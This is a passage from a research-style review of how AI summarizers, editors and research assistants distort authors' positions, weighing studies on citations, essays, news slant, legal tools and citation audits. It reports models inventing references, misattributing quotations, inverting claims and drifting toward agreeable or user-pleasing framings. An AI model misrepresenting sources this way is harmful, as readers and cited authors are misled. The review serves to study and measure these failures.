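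It makes sense that the changes accumulate in one direction, because a model that sees only the previous version can't restore a doubt that is no longer in the text. In the X-ray reports, sentences that had become firmer than the original rarely went back, but those that had become weaker often turned firmer later.

The 40% figure can't be applied directly to research agents. Their stages do different jobs, such as extracting, merging and condensing, and usually cut far more than a paraphrase does. Unlike in the experiment, an agent can also reopen the original paper before it writes the final sentence, which could help.

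## Experiments on whether the author's side survives

The experiments that come closest to measuring inversion and flattening mostly used citing sentences, student essays and political news instead of summaries of research papers. Their results apply to research assistants only to the extent that the tasks are similar.

### Citing sentences with less criticism

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu and colleagues removed the citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to fill the almost 64,000 gaps. For each gap, the model received the sentences immediately before and after, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works originally cited there. It had to name that many real papers and write the missing sentence. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized the original sentences.

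An LLM judge labelled 19% of the human sentences and 11–17% of each model's sentences as contrasting, meaning that they disputed the cited work or claimed to improve on it. Five of the six models also wrote more supporting sentences than the humans did. GPT-5.1 wrote the most, at 41% against the humans' 21%.

When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's was also contrasting in only 35–51% of cases and supporting in 12.5–31%. The reverse change, from supporting to contrasting, occurred in 4–8% of cases.

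The survival rate of 35–51% is higher than chance. A model that ignored the context would still match a contrasting sentence 11–17% of the time, because the models wrote contrasting sentences at that rate. The models therefore made some use of the surrounding text to decide where criticism belonged. The difference between how many sentences changed from contrasting to supporting and how many changed the other way is stronger evidence of a bias. Humans wrote about as many supporting sentences as contrasting ones, so unbiased mistakes should have changed similar numbers each way.

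The judge's errors can't explain the shift, because the three people who checked its labels also found it. By majority vote, they labeled 37% of a sample of human sentences as supporting, compared with 55% of GPT-5.1's replacements. Giving GPT-5.1 more context made little difference. When it received the whole paragraph and the citing paper's abstract for 600 of the gaps, its share of contrasting sentences stayed at about 10–11%, although the sample was chosen so that a third of the human sentences were contrasting.

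Giving GPT-5.1 live web search left its share of contrasting sentences at about 10%, so unfamiliarity with the papers that humans criticize doesn't seem to explain the low share. Unfamiliarity was a plausible cause because human authors tended to cite newer and less famous papers for contrast than for other purposes, and a model may never have seen a recent competitor. Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a general tendency of models to be agreeable, but they didn't test this.

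The models worked from the surrounding text and chose their own references, so none of this shows that a model misread a source. One gap came from a paper about AI systems that collaborate with people. The original text said that language models "fail to achieve functional ToM" (theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think). GPT-5.1 wrote instead that models can show emergent abilities of this kind, and cited a different paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*.

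The judge recorded a change from contrasting to supporting, but the new sentence fits the title of the paper it cites, and nothing in the neighbouring sentences suggested that the missing one was critical. The replacement dropped the citing authors' criticism but did not misrepresent the cited author.

Some references were invented, so they had no author to misrepresent. Liu and colleagues couldn't match about 60% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's references to a bibliographic database, and an audit of 100 of these unmatched references classified 73 as invented. That implies the model made up roughly 44% of all its references. The same calculation gives about 8% for GPT-5.1.

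The experiment is therefore most relevant to assistants that draft literature reviews, where the writer decides how to describe a disagreement. Such an assistant might list Pell alongside the advocates of homework as further work on the subject, giving readers no reason to suspect that she disagrees with them.

Machine-written peer reviews also give slightly higher scores than human ones. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to a language model. The average score was 4.13 from people and 4.43 from models. The abstract describes this as "a full point higher", but the difference is 0.3.

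### Essays edited by a model

Editing is closer to summarizing than filling a gap is, because the model is given the author's text. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. An expert had commented on each draft. They gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

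One student had weighed up the costs and benefits and come down, tentatively, against the cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the passage as follows:

| | Student's draft | Grammar edit |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
| Conclusion | "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" | "America is not ready for self-driving cars until we can implement them efficiently" |

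The edit inverts the student's comparison. The student thought the benefits were too small to justify the costs, but the edit implies that they are large enough. The conclusion stayed the same, so the passage now contradicts itself: America isn't ready for the cars *because* their drawbacks don't outweigh their benefits. The edit also dropped "perhaps", which is certainty inflation, and added a condition that the student never mentioned.

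Whether an auditor would catch the inversion depends on the claim being checked. Both versions are against the claim "America is ready for self-driving cars", so checking it would not reveal the change. The draft is also against "the benefits outweigh the drawbacks", but the edit appears to be in favour. Even here, a strict logical check might miss the change, because both comparisons would be true if the benefits and drawbacks were exactly equal, though no ordinary reader would take them that way.

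Other edits changed the argument in different ways. One student listed the points for and against the cars, granted that both sides had a case and concluded in favour of them. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the conclusion but removed the concession and most of the opposing points, which made the student sound more partisan. Another student reported only that the technology had arrived and was being tested. When Gemini expanded that paragraph, it added that the widespread use of such cars "presents a complex dual potential", so the student seemed to be balancing two sides.

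Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed conclusions, but they give examples rather than a rate. Their main measurement places each essay on a map according to its overall content. The models' edits moved essays further than the students' own revisions did, and moved most of them in the same direction. This is good evidence that the essays became more alike but weak evidence that they changed sides, because a move on the map can also reflect a change in tone or vocabulary. The models also cut the use of pronouns by about half, which could account for some of the movement.

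The expert comments also complicate the results because they covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A model told to correct only the grammar was therefore also reading advice on how to improve the argument. That advice might explain why a model added a condition, but it is unlikely to explain why one reversed a comparison.

Editing and summarizing also carry different risks. A model asked to improve a text has some freedom to change it, which a model asked for a summary doesn't. But a model can leave most sentences alone when editing, while a summary must omit most of them and may omit the author's conclusion. The student essays show that a model can reverse a comparison even when it has the original text, but they can't show how often this happens in summaries.

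### Essays written with a model

In another experiment, the same researchers asked 100 Americans to write an essay from scratch answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 55 people to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without it. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

Of the 55 people with access to the model, 28 generated little or no text with it, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people without access. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without a model were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be. The paper's introduction describes the result as "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", which could easily be misread as meaning that 70% of the essays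 changed.

Participants were randomly assigned access to a language model, but they chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been the most willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 participants who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the reported result covers only the heavy users. The questionnaires asked about creativity, writing preferences and attitudes to language models, so the researchers don't know what each participant thought about money and can't tell whether a neutral essay misrepresented its author.

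The result applies only loosely to summarizing. A request for an essay on money and happiness may leave the answer open, and "it depends" is a reasonable one. Pell's paper already contains an answer, so a model that gives balanced answers to open questions may still report her position correctly. The risk of misreporting is probably greater when the source is long and presents both sides before concluding in favor of one, because a balanced account would then look like a plausible summary.

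### Political leaning in news summaries

News articles have allowed much larger tests, because many lean to one political side and software can estimate whether a summary leans the same way. In an early test, Liu, Feng and colleagues (*P3SUM*, 2023) had six systems, including GPT-3.5 and the original ChatGPT, summarize 500 news articles. A classifier labelled each article and summary as left, centre or right, and the two labels differed in more than half the cases.

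Summaries written by humans did no better. The researchers applied the same classifier to the human-written reference summaries in two widely used news collections, and the summary's label differed from the article's in 57% of cases in one collection and 61% in the other. Liu, Feng and colleagues conclude that even these summaries, which developers treat as a gold standard, fail to preserve the author's perspective.

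Classifier errors probably explain a good part of this. In the XSum collection, 38% of the reference summaries moved two steps to the right, meaning that the classifier labelled the article left-wing and its summary right-wing. It is hard to believe that human writers did this to more than a third of the articles. One of the paper's own examples is just as doubtful. A system called BRIO summarized an article about the difficulties awaiting Joe Biden as president by saying that he must "confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change", and the classifier labelled this summary right-leaning.

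Liu, Feng and colleagues also built a summarizer, P3SUM, that tries to keep the leaning of the article. Most language models write one word after another, so a classifier that checks their work in progress sees only the beginning of a summary. P3SUM uses a *diffusion* model, which starts with random noise in place of the whole summary and refines it over 1,000 steps. At each step the classifier reads the entire draft, and the system adjusts the draft towards the article's leaning:

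$$\hat{S}_{\text{steered}}=\hat{S}+\lambda\,\nabla_{\hat{S}}\,f\big(y\mid \text{softmax}(\hat{S})\big)$$

Here $\hat{S}$ holds a score for every possible word at every position in the draft, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The function *f* measures how strongly the classifier associates the draft with the target leaning *y*. The gradient ∇ gives the change in the scores that would raise *f* fastest, and λ sets the size of the adjustment.

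The table shows how often the summary had the same leaning as the article:

| News collection | P3SUM | Best other system | P3SUM without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICS | 54.4% | 53.5% | 33.7% |
| CNN/DM | 55.3% | 48.7% | 39.5% |
| XSum | 54.8% | 53.2% | 52.4% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 13.7% over other systems, which is again a relative figure. P3SUM leads by 6.7 percentage points on CNN/DM and by less than 2 on the other collections. The test also favours P3SUM, because the classifier that steered its drafts also scored the results. Even with that advantage, its summaries matched the article's stance only a little more than half the time. Telling the other systems to preserve the article's stance raised their scores in 8 of 18 comparisons and lowered them in 10.

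A summary can keep an article's political leaning and still lose the author's position. The article about Biden said that the Senate, the Supreme Court and hostile voters would limit what he could do. P3SUM's summary covered only how different groups had voted. The classifier placed both the article and this summary in the centre, so the summary counted as a success. Another system, T5, included the limits on Biden in its summary, but the classifier labelled that summary left-leaning. T5 also mentioned a Republican Senate, which the article had predicted. The researchers fault T5 for this because the Democrats went on to win control, but T5 represented the article's author correctly on that point.

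Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of newer systems in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They used the built-in AI of three web browsers (Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet) to summarize 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. GPT-5.2 rated the slant of each article and summary on a five-point scale. About 31% of the slanted articles received a less slanted summary, and about 95% of the neutral articles received a neutral one.

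These figures imply that about 15% of summaries either softened a slant or introduced one. This excludes summaries that strengthened a slant, but it is still far below the 2023 rate of more than 50%. Better models may explain some of the drop, and a better judge probably explains some too. The judge, GPT-5.2, gave slant ratings that matched a human annotator's 80% of the time in a small sample, so some of the apparent loss of slant may be labelling error.

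On average, only 2.5% of the sentences in a summary contradicted the article, and many of these contradictions were small slips, such as a plural in place of a singular. The summaries that the researchers checked by hand had about ten sentences each, so up to a quarter of summaries could still contain a contradiction, but few of these would reverse the author's position. When a recent assistant summarizes a single news article, it seems much more likely to flatten the author's position than to reverse it.

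Xia and colleagues mostly present the loss of slant as an improvement, though they acknowledge that the summaries reflect less of what journalists and publishers intended. Liu, Feng and colleagues would count the loss as a failure. Both views can be right because slant has different sources, which the slant ratings don't distinguish. A neutral summary of a news report that describes a vote in loaded language loses little that the reader needs, but a neutral summary of a column arguing that a law should be repealed loses the point of the column.

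A neutral summary can hide an article's attitude toward the people it describes. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), an entry in a competition on how news articles portray people, asked GPT-4o whether an article cast a given person as a protagonist, an antagonist or an innocent. The model was right 93% of the time with the full article, 95% with a summary written to preserve the article's framing, and 69% with a summary written to be neutral. The request for neutrality therefore made the article's attitude harder to detect, while shortening alone did not.

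Summaries don't always lose slant equally on both sides. The browsers softened 41% of the articles favourable to Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. For articles about Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect how the writers expressed their views. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024), an earlier study of 20,344 articles, found that several models' summaries tilted towards the Democrats, most strongly on gun control. Such a tilt would make a model's errors depend on what the author believes, so an overall error rate would understate the risk for some authors and overstate it for others.

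Models can also add emphasis that the source lacks. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared summaries by 27 models with human-written ones for *framing*, the use of selective emphasis and omission to shape how readers see an event. The models' summaries often contained more framing, with especially high rates in science and public health. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most models tested changed the framing of interviews and product reviews in 14.5–16% of summaries, though Phi-3 mini, a small model, did so in 34.5%. These studies measure tone and emphasis, so their figures aren't rates of inversion, but they do show that a model's summary isn't necessarily more neutral than its source.

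### Negation

The simplest way to reverse a claim is to lose or misplace a "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer with and without a negation in 37–71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. According to the researchers, a negation makes the model suppress its original answer, but the answer still comes through when the suppression is too weak.

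Translation is a better comparison for summarizing, because the negation is already in the text and the model only has to carry it over. Models do much better at this. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that they preserved negation almost perfectly for most languages. The exception was negative sentences in Chinese, and some of those apparent failures may come from the checking software, which looked for particular negative words.

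A summary can keep the negative word and still reverse the claim. In the student's essay about self-driving cars, Claude Haiku kept "do not outweigh" but swapped the phrases on either side of it. A check for negative words would have missed that edit. We therefore can't use models' difficulty with "What is not the capital of Spain?" to estimate how often they reverse a source's claim, or their success in translation to rule out such reversals.

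### Views that the author reports and rejects

Court opinions are a demanding test of whether a model attributes views correctly, because a judge usually sets out the losing side's argument, and often a lower court's ruling, before rejecting it. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), researchers put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools and graded the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or misleading information for more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so for a third.

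The study prints ten of Westlaw's errors, and four of them state the opposite of what the court decided. In one, the tool reported that the Supreme Court of Alaska had ruled out compensation for emotional harm without physical injury. That was the trial court's decision, which the supreme court had reversed, so the tool inverted the supreme court's position by attributing the trial court's view to it.

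In two more of the ten errors, Westlaw's tool attributed a defendant's statement to the court. It reported that a federal appeals court had found a law unconstitutional, but the defendant had argued this, and the court had disagreed. In another answer, it reported that a court had recognized players' rights over what they created in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

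Westlaw's false or misleading answers seem to come mainly from reasoning errors. The researchers found reasoning errors behind 61% of them and poor retrieval behind 20%. For Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval was the more common cause, at 47%, compared with 28% for reasoning errors. The same kind of error may therefore need different remedies in different tools.

The ten examples aren't a random sample, and the study gives no separate rates for inversion or view misattribution. The tools also date from spring 2024. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem in the Westlaw and Lexis tools, which "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" attributed to them. This is one lawyer's experience, but it comes from ordinary work rather than questions designed to be difficult.

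The user's own side may also affect the summary. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) asked models to summarize court opinions from the standpoint of a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and others. The content and wording changed with the role. For example, summaries for the defence departed further from the court's phrasing than those for a judge. The study invited selective summaries, and the wording comparison doesn't show whether any summary got the court's decision wrong.

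Outside the law, some evidence suggests that models struggle to keep track of who believes what. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) tested whether models could identify each source in a text and how certain that source was that an event was real. They did particularly badly on nested beliefs, where the author reports what somebody else believes, as in Pell's first sentence. A model that can't analyse that sentence may still summarize it correctly by copying "most head teachers believe", so poor results on this task don't necessarily mean that a model will misattribute views in its summaries.

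A summary can also leave out whose view it is reporting. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in summaries of conversations, calls this "viewpoint distortion" and has a separate category for naming the wrong speaker. In a summary of a research paper, the first error easily turns into the second, because readers will assume that an unattributed claim is the cited author's.

None of these studies measures how often a summary of a research paper credits its author with a view the author rejects. For policy arguments, the nearest evidence is the comparison of European Parliament debates with their summaries, which often shifted the balance of arguments from one side to the other. But that comparison tested the balance of a whole debate, not any one speaker's position. None of the experiments used philosophical papers, where an author may spend most of the text building up a position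 to refute it.

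## Audits of research assistants in use

In the experiments, researchers chose the text the model worked from, whereas in an audit the assistant usually finds its own sources or reads a large collection of them. Auditors then check its answer. Audits are closer to how people use these tools, but auditors can seldom tell whether a mistake came from searching for sources, reading them or writing the answer.

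*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that an auditor can ask whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose, as well as whether it exists and supports the claim. Most of the audits below check whether the source supports the claim. None directly examines which side the cited author took, so their error rates have to be interpreted with some care.

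### Papers that exist but don't support the claim

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave three open-weight models unresolved biomedical questions, such as whether drugs acting on the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. The models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) could search ten biomedical databases in up to ten rounds before answering. Jeong built this set-up for research, but the task resembles what a commercial agent does.

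The models produced 4,863 citations, of which only about 35, or 0.7%, pointed to a record that doesn't exist. Two language models then judged whether the real papers supported the claims attached to them:

| Judge | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 61% | 28.1% | 10.6% |

The judges differ by about 5 percentage points on unsupported citations but by about 24 on fully supported ones. The finding that fewer than four citations in ten fully support their claims therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge. GLM-5.1 was also one of the three models tested, but it rated its own citations lowest.

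Both judges read only the title and abstract of each paper, so they may have missed evidence in the full text. When Jeong repeated the check on 149 citations with the full text, 16.1% were still unsupported. A comparison with a human reader raises more serious doubt about the judges' verdicts. One member of the research team, who is not a medical expert, labelled 50 citations without seeing those verdicts and found 6 unsupported, while GLM-5.1 found 18 and Opus found 11. Either the models are too strict or the human reader accepted papers that were merely on topic. Jeong leaves this open until experts have checked the sample.

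Many of these errors don't distort anyone's position. In one answer, a model correctly reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belongs to an eye study that doesn't mention vaccines. But a paper that contradicted the claim would get the same label, so we can't tell how much of the 10.6–15.9% comes from irrelevant sources and how much from contradictory ones.

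The rate also varies with how a model produced the text. Jeong had a model write reference answers to some of the questions, to help draft the marking scheme. Nearly all the papers cited in those answers exist, but about 74% of a sample of roughly 360 citations didn't support the claims they were cited for.

In the link check described earlier, Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of the web addresses cited by two commercial deep research agents had apparently never existed, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the difference. It cited an average of 113 addresses per question, of which 13.3%, or about 15 per report, were apparently invented. OpenAI's agent cited an average of 41, of which one or two were apparently invented. Both agents date from 2025, and the test covered only whether the pages existed.

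### What "partly supported" can contain

The largest category in GLM-5.1's verdicts is also the least informative. Suppose that a judge has Pell's four sentences as an abstract and has to choose one of Jeong's three labels for each of these claims, all of which cite her:

| Claim citing Pell | Error | Probable label |
|---|---|---|
| "Daily homework helps secondary pupils a little." | Certainty inflation | Partly supported |
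| "Daily homework does nothing for pupils' marks." | Overgeneralization | Partly supported |
| "Findings on daily homework are mixed." | Flattening | Partly supported |
| "Daily homework made no difference in eleven Welsh primary schools." | None, if the full paper places the schools in Wales | Partly supported |
| "Most head teachers believe in homework, and it raises marks." | View misattribution and inversion | Partly supported or unsupported |

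The same label covers sentences that drop a "may", an age limit or a conclusion, as well as an accurate sentence whose support was on page 3, which the judge couldn't see. Flattening can also go unlabeled, because "Pell studied daily homework" is fully supported without saying what Pell concluded.

Jeong's check suggests that the "partly supported" category includes serious errors. Jeong applied a stricter test to a sample of 25 partly supported citations and moved 10 to "unsupported". The test rejected papers that were only loosely related, studied the wrong population, or pointed in the wrong direction. The second of these faults is overgeneralization and the third is close to inversion, so some reversals may have been labeled "partly supported", which sounds like a minor fault. Jeong doesn't say how many of the 10 had each fault. With only 25 cases, the true share that would fail the stricter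 test could be anywhere from about a quarter to well over half.

A more useful label would record why the support is only partial. Judges would need little more time to choose between "the claim is less certain in the source", "the source covers fewer people" and "the information isn't in the abstract", and readers could then tell harmless gaps from distortions.

### Statements and whole answers

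Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did a similar audit of medical answers. Their paper, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, describes SourceCheckup, a program that writes medical questions, puts them to language models and checks whether the sources they cite support their statements. According to Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, the sources did not fully support 50–90% of responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

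The two figures may describe much the same performance despite the large difference between them. If 30% of statements are unsupported and the errors are independent, at least one unsupported statement will appear in 51% of answers with two statements and 88% of answers with six. Longer answers are therefore more likely to contain an error even if the error rate per statement is the same.

The judge's mistakes also add up across the statements in an answer. In the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time about whether a source was relevant. If a judge wrongly rejected 12% of supported statements, it would find fault with almost half of all five-statement answers in which every statement was supported, so the rate per statement is safer to quote. Neither headline figure separates statements that the source contradicts from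 those it simply doesn't contain.

*PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) misreports this study, stating that 50–90% of responses lacked full support "even in GPT-4o with web search". The range covers seven models, so applying it to GPT-4o alone makes web search look less helpful than it was.

*PaperAsk* tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as research assistants through their ordinary web pages, with people scoring the results. In one task, the assistant was given links to several papers, each with a claim about what the paper does, such as that it proposes scaling laws for a certain type of model. The assistant had to say whether each claim was right. The share of requests that failed rose from 12–18% with three papers per request to 54–72% with ten.

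A request failed if the assistant got a single claim wrong or left one out, so failures were bound to rise with the number of papers. If errors were independent, the assistants failed on about 4–6% of claims in the short requests and 7–12% in the long ones. They got worse with more papers, but much less than the published rates suggest. The claims also concerned a paper's subject, which is easier to identify than its author's stance, so an assistant could pass by recognizing that Pell writes about homework.

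In another task, the assistants had to find five simple items in each paper, including the last sentence of the introduction and the number of figures. They got at least one item wrong for 73–91% of papers, and often returned text from the abstract instead of the introduction. A user who asked what the author argues in the introduction might not notice the substitution.

### Accurate quotations, overconfident synthesis

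Al Kalbani and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown sources by choosing a literature they knew completely. Schultz and others had already reviewed the 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe thunderstorms in western Europe. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 articles to three commercial tools: OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5), and Google's NotebookLM (probably running Gemini 3.5). These are the most recent systems in any of the audits here.

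Each tool first built a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation. A script then searched for the quotations in the articles:

| | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations given | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Word for word | 100 | 101 | 94 |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial (of 84) | 66 | 34 | 65 |

The tools' quotations were nearly perfect, but the tools were much worse at judging whether an article discussed the Spanish plume or only mentioned it. All three recognized the 18 articles, out of 102, that discuss it at any length. But they also classed 40–79% of the other 84, which mention it in passing, as substantial discussions.

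This is almost the reverse of flattening, because the tools overstated how far authors had engaged with the subject. A reviewer who relied on the database would think that dozens of meteorologists had examined an idea they had only mentioned. The tools could also attribute to an article an idea it did not contain. The earlier review had recorded a prefrontal trough (a band of low pressure ahead of a weather front) in seven articles. NotebookLM found six of these but also reported a trough in 33 others. Codex added none but found only one of the seven. The researchers treated the earlier review as correct throughout, but it may have missed some of the troughs that NotebookLM reported.

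The tools then each wrote a synthesis of the literature on ten themes. Two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one. Average scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5 for truthfulness and from 2.3 to 4.2 for insight. One expert, who had led the earlier review, gave Claude's text much higher marks than the other did.

The clearest distortion was overstated certainty. The tools had instructions not to describe anything as a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, but NotebookLM reported "absolute consensus" on one point. The expert who had led the earlier review noticed that all three tools' answers sounded unusually confident when the theme was agreement in the literature. Asking an assistant what scholars agree on may therefore be riskier than asking what each of them found, because the question implies that they agree.

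NotebookLM also misattributed a view to Fery and Faranda (2024). It quoted a sentence as theirs that does not appear in their article but does appear, word for word, in a referee's comment on their manuscript. A hasty checker who searched for the exact words would have found them and might have accepted the attribution.

The experts noticed other errors that a citation check would miss. One text described a warm conveyor belt, a stream of rising warm air, as bringing cooler air. Another described the plume as moist, contrary to its original definition. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so the tool may have represented them faithfully. Because the experts rated whole themes, the study can't show how common false or distorted sentences are.

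### Literature reviews written by a model

Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, looked more closely at how a model presents individual authors. They collected 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable, a subject they know well. Claude 4 picked 31 as the most relevant, and the researchers picked their own 31. Only six papers were in both sets. Claude then wrote a 1,500-word review of each set from the same prompt.

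The review based on Claude's selection of papers was mainstream and politically neutral, while the one based on the researchers' selection was critical and had much more about power and the legacy of colonialism. Nobody had asked for either slant. A review can give a lopsided picture of a field through its choice of papers alone, even if it misstates none of them.

Some sentences did give only a source's topic and not its findings. One says that a paper "identifies how learning and innovation networks across Europe frame adaptation strategies", but not what the paper found about them. Lahlou and colleagues compare such sentences to the work of students who have read only the abstracts. They also point out that precision takes space. The model had 1,500 words for 31 papers, or about 48 words each, and it left 11 of the papers in the researchers' selection out of its review.

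The most instructive error concerns a study of Dutch farmers by Zwartkruis and colleagues. Claude correctly reported that nature conservation provides less than 10% of income on 81% of the participating farms, but took this as a reason to doubt that sustainability can ever depend on markets. The paper gives these figures while discussing how essential subsidies have been in keeping farmers involved. Checking each fact would confirm the numbers but probably miss the inference, and readers would come away with the wrong idea of what the paper argues.

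The researchers then asked Claude to improve its review in light of a critical comparison with their own edited version. Claude now wrote that the Dutch study demonstrates a failure of the field's main theory, whose account of change "breaks down entirely". According to Lahlou and colleagues, a key contribution of the study was to show the value of *combining* that theory with two others. If they are right, Claude presented authors who build on a theory as refuting it. Lahlou and colleagues quote the passage to show how the text became more radical with each round, and they suggest that Claude was following the direction it detected in their edits.

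The study is qualitative and covers one subject and essentially one model, and the researchers were judging Claude's work against their own. It can't supply an error rate, but it is useful because it shows distortions that readers can find only if they know the papers, and that most of the larger audits have no category for.

### News assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC coordinated the largest audit by human readers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini the same 30 questions. Journalists at each broadcaster rated the answers, 2,709 in all, for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

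The auditors found significant problems in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy (20%), missing context (14%) and confusion of opinion with fact (6%). Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other three assistants (about 34% on average).

The wording of the questions may partly explain Gemini's poor result. The broadcasters began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to NPR" but linked to other outlets or gave no link. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that the instruction may have prompted this. The journalists were also judging how the assistants treated their own employers' work, and the report uses the results to argue for regulation. Publishers therefore have reason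 to be strict, though that doesn't make the ratings wrong.

The 45% includes missing links and outdated facts, such as answers in late May 2025 that named Francis as the current pope a month after his death. Confusing opinion with fact is closer to stance distortion. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", which was a Czech politician's opinion in the interview it used as a source. Perplexity repeated a claim about Tesla owners from a satirical column without saying that the column was satire.

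In some answers, the assistant attributed a position to a source that had none. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. In the table of stances described earlier, this would be a move from "undecided" to "against". An assistant reading academic papers could make the same mistake whenever an author is silent on a point.

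Quotation was less reliable than in the later test on 102 articles. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. Perplexity, for example, quoted a statement that the criteria for joining the European Union "remain unmet" by Türkiye, but the source said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". Both versions are unfavourable to Türkiye's application, but the misquotation replaces a refusal to negotiate with a judgement on the country. The systems in the later test were newer, but they were also given the articles and didn't have to search for them, so the improvement can't be credited to better models alone.

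The BBC had run a similar audit in December 2024. From that round to the next, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The improvement is more impressive because the second round used free versions of the assistants, while the first mostly used paid ones. But the rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers, and their questions and definitions differed somewhat.

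### How many of the errors are reversals

The audits count different things, as the table shows. The last row is the 2024 test of legal research tools discussed in the previous section.

| Audit | Systems | Scorer | Unit | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong | Three open-weight models, 2026 | Language models | One citation | 10.6–15.9% unsupported |
| Wu and colleagues (SourceCheckup) | GPT-4o with web search | Language model, checked by doctors | One statement | About 30% unsupported |
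| Wu and colleagues (*PaperAsk*) | Three web assistants, 2025 | People | A request with 3–10 claims | 12–72% failed |
| Al Kalbani and colleagues | Three commercial tools, 2026 | Script | One quotation | 0–7% altered |
| EBU and BBC | Four free assistants, 2025 | Journalists | Whole answer | 45% with a significant problem |
| *Hallucination-Free?* | Three legal tools, 2024 | Researchers | Whole answer | From over one in six to one in three false or misleading |

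None of these totals can be broken down into reversals, missing support and lost qualifications. The legal study comes closest to allowing this, since four of the ten Westlaw errors it prints are reversals. Those ten are only illustrations, so the 40% share can't be applied to all of Westlaw's errors to conclude that about 13% of its answers contain reversals.

Reversals may well be unusually common in law, because a search for a legal claim will often return the passage where the losing side makes it. Most research papers devote less space to views their authors reject. In the browser study of news summaries, contradictions were rare and often trivial. Reversals therefore probably make up a small share of errors in ordinary summaries and a larger share where authors argue against opposing views. This inference comes from legal and news texts rather than research papers, but an auditor could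 easily test it by adding "contradicted" to the list of labels.

### Comparison with human authors

Only Jeong's audit uses nearly the same unit as the medical audits of human authors, one citation attached to one claim. Baethge and Jergas found major errors in 8.0% of human citations, somewhat below the 10.6–15.9% of machine citations that Jeong's language-model judges called unsupported. Differences in method could explain a gap this small. People graded the human citations using the full papers, while Jeong's judges used abstracts, and the only human check on those judges suggests that they may be too strict. Jeong's audit also used unsettled questions, for which a fully supportive paper may be hard to find.

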